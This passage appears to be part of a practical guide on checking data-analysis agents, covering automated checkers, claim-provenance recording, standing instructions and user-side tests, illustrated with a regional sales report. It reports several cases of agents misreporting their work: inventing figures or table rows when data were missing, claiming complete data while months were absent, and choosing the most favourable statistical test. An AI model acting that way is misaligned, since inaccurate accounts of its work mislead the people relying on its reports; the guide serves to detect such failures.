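The model was judging figures it couldn't verify. Suppose the sales agent reads North's monthly amounts and correctly reports a total of 130 for the second year. None of the rows contains 130, so a model that only reads them may well mistake it for an invented figure. To check the total, it would have to add up the rows, which models do unreliably without code.

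Kaynar and colleagues therefore gave most of the work to ordinary program code, in four checks:

1. The program extracts the main figures from the answer and looks for them in everything the tools returned. If none of them appears anywhere, it rejects the answer.
2. If the answer contains no figure to check, as in "North has grown strongly", the program asks the agent to restate its result and checks the new version.
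3. For sums, averages and counts, the program repeats the calculation from the rows that the agent retrieved. It does this before it rejects anything under the first check, so the correct total of 130 passes. A total of 140 would not match the rows, and the program would reject it.
4. A language model checks whether the answer addresses the question. It would object if the manager asked about growth in sales and the report gave growth in the number of orders. Its prompt tells it not to judge the numbers and never to reject an honest report that data were unavailable.

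A rejected answer goes back to the agent with an explanation, and the agent can revise it once, so a correct answer rejected by mistake isn't automatically lost.

| Safeguard | Correct answers | Wrong or unsupported answers | Wrong or unsupported answers with partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Honesty instruction | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Checker without the fourth check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
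| Full checker | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |

Anyone can add the honesty instruction, and it reduced false answers almost as much as the checker did without its fourth check. The checker's main advantage is that it also helped the agents reach more correct answers.

Some of that advantage may come from a supervising model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which monitored each run and, once an error had appeared, could advise the agent up to five times, for example to try another source. Sonnet 4.6 is more capable than any of the four agents, and Kaynar and colleagues don't report results for the four checks without it. The weakest agents improved most, with Llama 3.1 8B going from 19% to 39% correct. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of false answers fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. Some correct answers were lost because the recalculation was sometimes based on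 a misreading of the task, for instance when the answer was a total converted into another unit. The supervision added 6.4 model calls to a typical run of 11 steps, which makes the agent slower and more expensive.

The checker was least effective with partial data. If the agent receives only half of the rows, a total that matches those rows passes the recalculation. The supervisor helped little because it waited for an error, and partial data don't produce one. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data.

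Two other kinds of invented figure can get through. The first check rejects an answer only if none of its main figures appears in a tool return, so it would pass a report that compares North's real 30% with an invented industry average of 4%. It would also pass a 12% that the agent calculated from made-up sales of 100 and 112, because the 12% appears in a program's output.

Kuznetsov and colleagues' systems address this problem by inspecting the code before it runs. They stop programs that fill data variables with random numbers, a rule that has already caught real cases, and flag results that the agent has typed in as fixed lists. Another rule fails any run in which the agent retrieves data at least three times and calculates nothing from them. Rules like these can misfire because a program may contain typed-in numbers for a good reason, such as a sales target that the manager gave in her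 question.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

An agent can record the source of each claim as it works, instead of leaving a checker to work out afterwards where a figure came from. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to do this.

As the agent's code runs, the software records which values each calculation reads and which it produces. The model then adds claims with two commands. "Bind" attaches a sentence to a value that the code has produced, such as "North's sales grew by 30%" to the result 0.30. The software rejects the command if the value doesn't exist. "Infer" derives a new claim from earlier ones and requires a reason. From "North grew by 30%" and "South grew by 15%", the model could infer that North has the higher growth rate. The final report consists of claims from this record, and a reader can trace each one back through the calculations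 to the original file. If the agent had typed in the 100 and the 112, the reader could trace the claim only to those numbers, not to the spreadsheet.

Jin and colleagues measured the share of claims in each agent's answers that the agent's own evidence supported. The share was 87.61% for VeriGraph and 59.52% for the same small model used as an ordinary agent with Python. The best ordinary agent, which ran on GPT-5.4, reached 78.52%. (The lead of about 14 points given in the paper's text is VeriGraph's lead over Claude 4.5 Opus.) VeriGraph's overall accuracy was about the same as that of Claude 4.5 Opus, so the extra record-keeping did not make its answers noticeably worse.

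Support for individual claims doesn't guarantee a useful answer, though. One version of the model, which had practised the commands but not learned from complete analyses, supported 95% of its claims but scored 6 on TableBench, a set of questions about tables. The full version scored 74. "Bind" also doesn't check whether the sentence describes the value correctly. An agent could label the 8% it calculated from ten months of data "North's annual growth", and the software would accept it. But a reviewer would know which sentence and calculation to compare.

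An end-user builder can't train a model like this, but she can ask an ordinary agent to list the source of every figure. Jin and colleagues found that prompting for a structured record improved the support for claims, although less than training did.

### Asking for doubts early

An agent may overlook missing months partly because its procedure includes no check for them. Chen and Arifuzzaman, of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested this explanation in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*. They gave agents data-preparation tasks from ten families of real data with known traps, such as incomplete coverage or units that needed converting. They scored separately whether the agent's data were correct and whether it reported the problems.

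Their procedure adds three stages around the agent's normal work. Before the analysis, a model reads the task and lists the goals, the files likely to matter and the topics the answer should cover. The agent then does the analysis and may depart from this plan if the data contradict it. Afterwards, a model reviews the answer and a program checks the format of the files. If there is a problem, the agent tries again or refers the task to a person.

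With this procedure, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 90% of the relevant problems, up from 74%, and its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.90. Without the procedure, the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 85% and scored 0.82. Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that agents often leave out warnings because they aren't asked for them, not because they can't give them.

The higher score overstates how much the analysis improved. Planning led to better first attempts, which account for 57% of the gain, but another 48% came from more tolerant handling of badly packaged answers. Trying again after the review added only 6%, and tasks that went worse with the procedure took away about 10%. The packaging may also partly explain the rise in reported problems. Still, the review's small contribution suggests that a builder will gain more by asking the agent to think about the data before it calculates than by adding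 "check your answer" at the end.

Naming a likely problem also helps. Without the added procedure, Haiku reported 57% of the problems that the prompt didn't mention and 76% of those it did. The procedure raised these rates to 74% and 93%. The manager knows that regional offices sometimes send their sales figures late, so she can put that in the instructions.

Without the procedure, Haiku and Sonnet together missed 36 of 37 cases in which the documentation did not match the format of the data, but only 1 of 38 problems with units. A builder who uploads a description of her columns should check that it is still correct, because the agent is unlikely to report that it isn't. The procedure did not help two weaker models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini. One stopped early, and the other filled its working memory with tool output before it could finish.

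### Standing instructions for the sales agent

The following instructions show one way a builder could apply these findings to the regional sales agent. Nobody has tested them as a set.

> 1. "Sales" means the amount sold minus refunds. "Growth" means the percentage change from the first year to the second. Also give the change in amount.
> 2. Before calculating, list the columns and months you will use and anything in the file that could make the result misleading. Regional offices sometimes send their figures late.
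> 3. Use code for every calculation. Print the number of rows and the months found for each region. Each region should have 24 months, with one row per month.
> 4. Begin the report with "DATA STATUS: OK" or "DATA STATUS: FAILED". Choose FAILED if the file does not open, a column is empty or unreadable, or a region has missing or repeated months.
> 5. If the status is FAILED, name what is missing and leave out every figure that depends on it. A report without figures is an acceptable answer.
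> 6. Do not fill gaps with estimated, sample or remembered numbers, or with data from another period.
> 7. After each figure, name the columns and months it comes from.

The expected number of months is the most important detail here. An instruction to "make sure the data are complete" leaves the agent to guess what complete means, and 22 months of valid numbers look fine. If the instructions say to expect 24 months, a count of 22 for North contradicts them, and the agent has a reason to write FAILED instead of reporting 8% growth. The manager has to update the number when the file covers a longer period, or the agent will reject good data.

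The agent may still ignore an instruction, as many of the educators' chatbots did, or say it found 24 months without counting them. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that adding more rules doesn't reliably fix this. The instructions also can't reveal a mistake in the file itself, such as cancelled orders in the sales column.

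## Which checks tell a user whether a result can be trusted?

If the sales column includes cancelled orders by mistake, the manager can find out by comparing the agent's total with the finance department's accounts. The accounts are a good test because they don't depend on the agent, its instructions or the spreadsheet. Asking the agent the same question again depends on all three, so it can reveal much less. Neither check requires her to read code.

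### Counting rows and recomputing figures

Counting is the quickest check. The manager filters the spreadsheet by region and year and counts the remaining rows. She compares this count with the one she expects and the one the agent reports, then checks the agent's totals against a total from another source. A low count reveals missing months. A total that is too high suggests that the agent counted orders twice or added an "all regions" row to the regional ones. A checking program inside the agent, like the one Kaynar and colleagues built, checks only the rows that reached it, so it can't replace a count of the original file.

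Extra rows in a table often lead models to wrong answers. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and changed the tables without changing the right answers. Adding rows that weren't real records, such as totals or samples, was the most damaging change for all eight models, even though labels identified them as such.

A count helps only if the user knows what number to expect. *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, describes an agent that was asked to select jobs by education requirement and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838. It had searched the education requirement column but not the job descriptions, which also contained requirements. A user who expected 11,838 would have noticed that almost a quarter were missing, but one who checked the result by filtering the same column would also have got 9,073 and taken it as confirmation.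 Counts and totals also don't reveal errors such as swapped labels for North and South, which leave them unchanged.

Tracing a figure takes longer but reveals more. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents, includes a procedure for listing every specific value in the answer and finding the tool output or calculation it came from. A value with no such origin is fabricated. The manager can do the same without code. She asks the agent which file, columns and filters it used for North's 30%, opens the original file, applies the filters and selects the cells. The spreadsheet program displays their sums, 100 and 130, and she calculates the percentage herself.

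A user who recomputes a result has to use the original file, because an agent can calculate correctly from a table it made up. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that had to combine the results of earlier studies. One source had its numbers in images, and the tool returned a message that they were unreadable. The agent wrote assumed values into its code, calculated from them, and reported one effect with a p-value of 0.047. Anyone who recomputed that result from the agent's table would have got the same answer. Some of the other inputs were real, and the researchers found that such cases were rare.

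Recomputing can reveal invented figures, wrong rows and wrong formulas. It won't reveal a misreading that the user copies from the agent's explanation, as one participant did in Gu and colleagues' study. The manager should therefore write down what she means by growth before she reads how the agent calculated it. Recomputing by selecting cells also works only for sums, counts, averages and simple percentages, so she can't check a regression this way.

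### Questions with known answers and files with known gaps

A known-answer test is a question whose correct answer the user already knows. If the finance department has published regional growth rates for an earlier period, the manager can start a new conversation, give the agent that period's file and ask for the same rates. She should include the kinds of question she plans to ask, and a few awkward ones, such as one about a region with many refunds. Public data are a poor choice because the model may have memorized the answer, as some of Bertran and colleagues' agents had with the red-card study.

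Such a test can reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time, such as ignoring refunds, but not one that occurs only with a new file or a different kind of question. An answer that looks wrong may also come from a different reading of the question. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, examined 79 database questions from a well-known benchmark that each had two valid readings. Four models' accuracy rose from 25% to 57% when either reading counted as correct. The manager therefore has to define her terms in the question or the standing instructions before she can call a different number an error.

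A user can test how the agent handles missing data by copying the file, deleting a month or column that the answer needs, and asking her usual question. The agent should say what is missing and withhold the figures that depend on it. She should also ask the question with the original file, to check that the agent doesn't withhold figures when the data is complete.

Many agents would fail a test with an unanswerable question. Shi and colleagues also removed necessary columns, values or files from tables, or added contradictory information, so that nobody could answer the question. A clear refusal or request for clarification scored 1, an answer that acknowledged the problem scored 0.5, and an answer without a valid warning scored 0. GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, 24%, and gave no valid warning in about two-thirds of cases. The other seven models averaged between 6% and 15%. Scores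 rose significantly when the prompt alerted the models to such problems, but stayed low.

Across all models, the score was 16.5% when something was missing but only 0.5% when the data conflicted. One spreadsheet of staff evaluations had two columns called "Total Score", and GPT-5.5's software added a suffix to one of the names. GPT-5.5 compared the columns, found that they differed in 399 rows, and used the one without the suffix. It reported that 58% of staff were high performers, but the other column gave 70%. A user can't count on the agent to report duplicate column names or repeated months, but can check for them in a minute.

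Testing an agent with missing data is sensible because agents tend to invent results when data are missing. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) examined 1,275 replies from a flight-search agent in actual use. In 25 replies, the model garbled or recombined real rows. In five, it made up rows entirely, and each time the table it needed had never arrived. Passing a missing-data test still shows only that the agent detected that particular gap.

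### How many checks are enough

A report may contain too many figures to check them all. Suppose that 5% of an agent's figures are false and the manager recomputes ten at random. The probability that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so she has only about a 40% chance of finding a false one. To have a 95% chance, she would need to check 59 figures, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

This assumes that errors occur independently and that she recognises a false figure when she recomputes it. Errors in a real report often cluster. If the agent ignored refunds, most of South's figures may be wrong while all of North's are right, so ten checks on North would reveal nothing. The odds are also a little better in a short report. If one of 20 figures is false, checking ten finds it half the time. It usually makes sense to recompute every figure the decision depends on and a few of the rest,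 picked at random.

Known-answer tests have a similar limit. An agent that fails a share *p* of questions passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 - *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is 30 or more.

| Tests, all passed | The failure rate may still be as high as |
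|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

These are upper limits with 95% confidence, and the true rate may be much lower. They hold only if the test questions are a random sample of those the manager will ask, and if the agent and the kind of data stay the same. Thirty versions of one question about growth are closer to one test than to thirty.

Few people will write 30 tests for a small agent, but five are still useful for identifying a bad one. An agent that is wrong half the time has only a 3% chance of passing all five.

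### Repeating and rewording the question

To repeat a run properly, the manager uses the same file and wording but opens a new conversation each time, so that the agent can't see its earlier answer. If five runs give different growth rates, she can look for the choice that the agent makes differently between runs and specify it in the instructions. Cui and Alexander recommend many runs for this reason.

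Agreement between runs is less informative because they can share an error. Suppose the agent ignores refunds in 90% of its runs. Five runs will all ignore them 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and all include them about once in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If all five agree, they are almost certainly wrong. Repeating the analysis reveals errors that vary by chance, but not ones that recur, such as the miscounted eyes in the hospital study.

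*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether a model's agreement with itself indicates a correct answer on difficult multiple-choice science questions. Participants in a graduate course collected 50 answers per question from each model they tested. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the question sets, and 48% of these repeated answers were wrong. Its most common answer was wrong 52% of the time overall, so answers with strong agreement were only slightly more likely to be right. Agreement was a better sign in a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, where 20% of the repeated answers were wrong, compared with 37% overall.

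These were exam questions, and GPT-4.1 is an old model. But *When Stability Fails* (2026) found the same problem when three models had to pick out the genes that passed a significance threshold. Each model gave nearly the same list every time, yet some lists had no genes in common with the list from standard statistical software.

Rewording a question without changing its meaning shows whether the result depends on the phrasing. To find a choice the agent made without disclosing it, a user can instead ask for each possible meaning separately. Xu and colleagues give the example of a request for "the average rental price per day" of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the daily prices of $3 and $1 gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average rental period gives $1.50. All four models they tested, including Claude Sonnet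 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, averaged the daily prices. Two mentioned the choice, and only Sonnet also gave the other result.

Across 204 such tests, a model that left out one reading usually computed it correctly when asked for it directly (72% to 94% of the time, depending on the model). The main difficulty is that the user has to think of the other reading. To address this, Xu and colleagues had a model first decide whether a request was ambiguous and then answer each reading in a separate call. This raised the share of ambiguous requests that had every reading answered by 29 to 63 percentage points over giving a single answer. The manager can do something similar by asking, "In what ways could someone reasonably calculate this?" and then requesting each calculation separately. If all the answers share a fault, such as missing months, rewording the request won't reveal it.

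### Asking a second model

A second model is a better check than a rerun if it makes different errors from the first. The manager can give a model from another company the same file, instructions and question, without showing it the first answer. Cui and Alexander advise using models from at least two providers.

Different models make the same mistakes surprisingly often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions, counting how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. Ding did the same for GPT-4.1 and three Claude models, but each pair had only 12 to 15 questions that both got wrong.

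| Comparison | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 71 models, three wrong options per question | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, 349 models, usually nine wrong options | 42% | 13% |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 with each Claude model | 50–71% | 27–38% |

More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) also found that 38 models shared errors more often than chance would predict, but the excess varied widely between pairs. It was about half as large for pairs whose writing was least similar in structure as for the most similar pairs. A user has no easy way to measure this before choosing a second model.

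The percentages in the table cover only questions that both models get wrong, so they aren't the share of one model's errors that a second model would miss. Suppose two models each answer 20 of 100 questions incorrectly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about four questions. If they gave the same wrong answer to 60% of those, they would agree on about two false answers. If both were wrong on 12 questions instead, the same rate would give about seven matching false answers, and comparing the models would reveal about 13 of the first model's 20 errors.

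Two agents are unlikely to report the same wrong growth rate by chance, because so many wrong values are possible. But they can both reach it by making the same mistake. For example, two agents that ignore refunds will both report 15% for South. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) suggests that such mistakes often come from the question and the tables rather than from a particular model. Four models from different developers left out a necessary category, such as a region or year, in 18% to 23% of their queries, though these similar rates don't prove that the models failed on the same questions.

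Shared errors also occur in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

Taking a vote among several models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on nearly every question, but the models that got it wrong tended to choose the same wrong option.

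Disagreement between two agents is more useful than agreement because it gives the manager a specific figure to recompute. If one agent reports 15% for South and another reports 6%, at least one has made a mistake, or they read the question differently. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that even leading models disagree widely when they label data for research, so a second model should expose some errors.

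### Testing the agent on shuffled data

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's "yes" depends on the data at all by shuffling the values in each column of a table separately. In the table of eight shops, for example, shop A might receive shop F's growth rate and shop C's advertising budget. Every column keeps the same values, but any link between the columns is now accidental. A sound agent should conclude that the shuffled data don't support a relationship.

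They ran OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets from published research, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent gave its conclusion as a score from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes"). It analysed each dataset 100 times with the real values and 100 times with the shuffled ones. Each run also included one of five changes that should not mislead an expert:

- irrelevant extra columns
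- anonymous column names, such as "feature1"
- column names in the wrong places, with the descriptions of the data unchanged
- a statement that the answer is probably yes
- a statement that the answer is probably no.

Rewolinski and colleagues then applied two checks to the scores. The Yes check requires the average score on the real data to be above 50 by more than chance would explain. The Overlap check compares the spread of scores on the real data with the spread on the shuffled data. An overlap of 0 means the two sets of scores are completely separate, and 1 means they are the same. To pass this check, a result needed an overlap below 0.2.

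| Question | Average score, shuffled data | Average score, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get better ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher perform better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Does children's reliance on others' choices vary with culture and age? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | Neither |

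Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and the school data passed only the Yes check. The paper reports that a "yes" was not well supported in six of the 11. The agent's average answer was "no" for five of those six, so this doesn't mean it was usually wrong on them. But someone who runs the agent only once could get an unsupported "yes", because every dataset had at least one run that produced a "yes". For eight datasets, five to ten runs gave the same result as all 100 at least 95% of the time. The mortgage and school questions needed 50 to 100 runs.

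Some answers based on the shuffled data were plainly wrong. When asked whether having children reduces extramarital affairs, the agent found p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which are no evidence of a link, but still gave a score of 80. In other runs it tried several tests and based its answer on the most favourable one. Asking a second agent about confidence didn't help much either. It reviewed each analysis and estimated how often a repeat would give a more positive answer, but its estimates correlated only weakly with the results of the other runs (rank correlations of 0.34 for the real data and 0.18 for the shuffled data).

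One of the 11 datasets was the red-card data. Three data scientists scored the 29 human teams' reports on the same 100-point scale, and 76% scored above 50, compared with 86% of the agent's analyses. The agent's scores clustered around 70 and 40, while the human scores were more evenly spread. So the agent was not unusual in giving inconsistent answers, although the published study may have been in its training data.

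Nobody has checked how well a small version of this test works, but the manager could try one on her question of whether advertising goes with growth. She makes several copies of the table, shuffles the growth figures in each, and asks the agent her usual question about every copy. If it finds a strong link in most of them, its "yes" for the real table means little. One copy isn't enough, because in a table of eight shops, shuffling will put the highest growth rate in the same row as the largest budget one time in eight and make the link look strong again.

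Passing both checks doesn't show that one thing caused the other, because a link that comes only from the difference between city and village shops also disappears when she shuffles the table. Shuffling also doesn't help check the answer to "Which region has grown most?", because some region will have the highest growth in any table.

### The checks applied to the regional sales report

Suppose the agent reports, "DATA STATUS: OK. South has grown most, by 15%, from 400 to 460. North has grown by 8%, from 100 to 108." The manager doesn't know that the spreadsheet lacks North's last two months, or that the agent ignored the instruction to subtract refunds. She starts with the checks that compare the report with the source.

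1. **Count the rows.** She filters by region and finds 24 rows for South but only 22 for North. November and December of the second year are missing. She gets them from the regional office, adds their sales of 22 to the file and runs the agent again. It now reports growth of 30% for North, from 100 to 130, so North has grown fastest.
2. **Compare the total.** The agent's figures for the second year add up to 590, but the accounts show 555. The agent has 35 too much.
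3. **Recompute.** She filters for South's second year. The sales column adds up to 460 and the refunds column to 35, which leaves 425. South's growth is therefore 25 on 400, or about 6%, not 15%. She rewrites the instruction to name both columns, and the next report gives 30% and 6%.
4. **Ask questions with known answers.** She gives the agent an older file and asks for five figures that the finance department has already published. All five are right. The agent's failure rate could still be as high as 45%, so she treats this as a check for serious faults only.
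5. **Remove data.** In one copy of the file she deletes the refunds column, and the agent writes "FAILED". In another she deletes South's row for March of the second year, which had net sales of 34. The agent writes "OK" and reports that South's sales fell by 2%. She now knows that she has to count the rows herself every time.
6. **Repeat.** Five new conversations with the complete file all give 30% and 6%.
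7. **Reword.** She asks separately for growth in amount and growth as a percentage. North leads on both, by 30 to 25 in amount and 30% to 6% in rate, so the choice of measure doesn't affect the answer.
8. **Ask a second model.** Another company's model gives 15% for South. She doesn't need a third model to decide between them, because she has already added up the cells.

The first three checks found both errors and need only filters and a few sums. If she had started by repeating the question, all five runs could easily have named South. From now on, she can do the first three checks every month and the others only when something changes.

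### When to ask an analyst and when to test again

The manager should stop and ask an analyst if a difference remains that she can't explain. If the agent's total were still 35 too high after she had looked at refunds, cancelled orders and duplicates, another run would not tell her why. She also needs help in these situations:

- The answer keeps changing between runs after she has defined the terms.
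- The question is about a cause, a forecast or statistical significance, so she can't check the result by adding up cells.
- The agent had to join several tables, and she can't tell how many rows the result should have.
- A mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse, as in a decision to close a region's office.

The analyst will need the original file, the standing instructions, the record of the steps and every version of the question, including the ones she abandoned. With only the final report, the analyst could check little more than she can.

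Test results apply only to the agent and the kind of data that the manager tested. If the vendor replaces the model, the agent may get better or worse at her particular questions, so the manager should record the date and model name with each test. Ding couldn't tell which versions of GPT-4.1 had produced his main results, because nobody had recorded them.

Changing the file can affect results as much as changing the model, even if the new file contains the same information. When Shi and colleagues altered tables without changing the right answers, Claude Sonnet 5 failed 9% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, GPT-5.5 failed 13%, and the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B failed 37%. Some of these failures would probably have occurred in a rerun with the original tables. Changing the order of rows or columns did relatively little harm, but reorganising the data across several sheets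 was among the most damaging changes for most models.

The manager should therefore keep her test files and the correct answers, and repeat the tests whenever the model, the instructions or the layout of the spreadsheet changes. The vendor may change the model without telling her, so she should also run a few tests before any important report. If the agent passed 30 tests before an update and five after it, only the five count for the new version, and its failure rate could again be as high as 45%.
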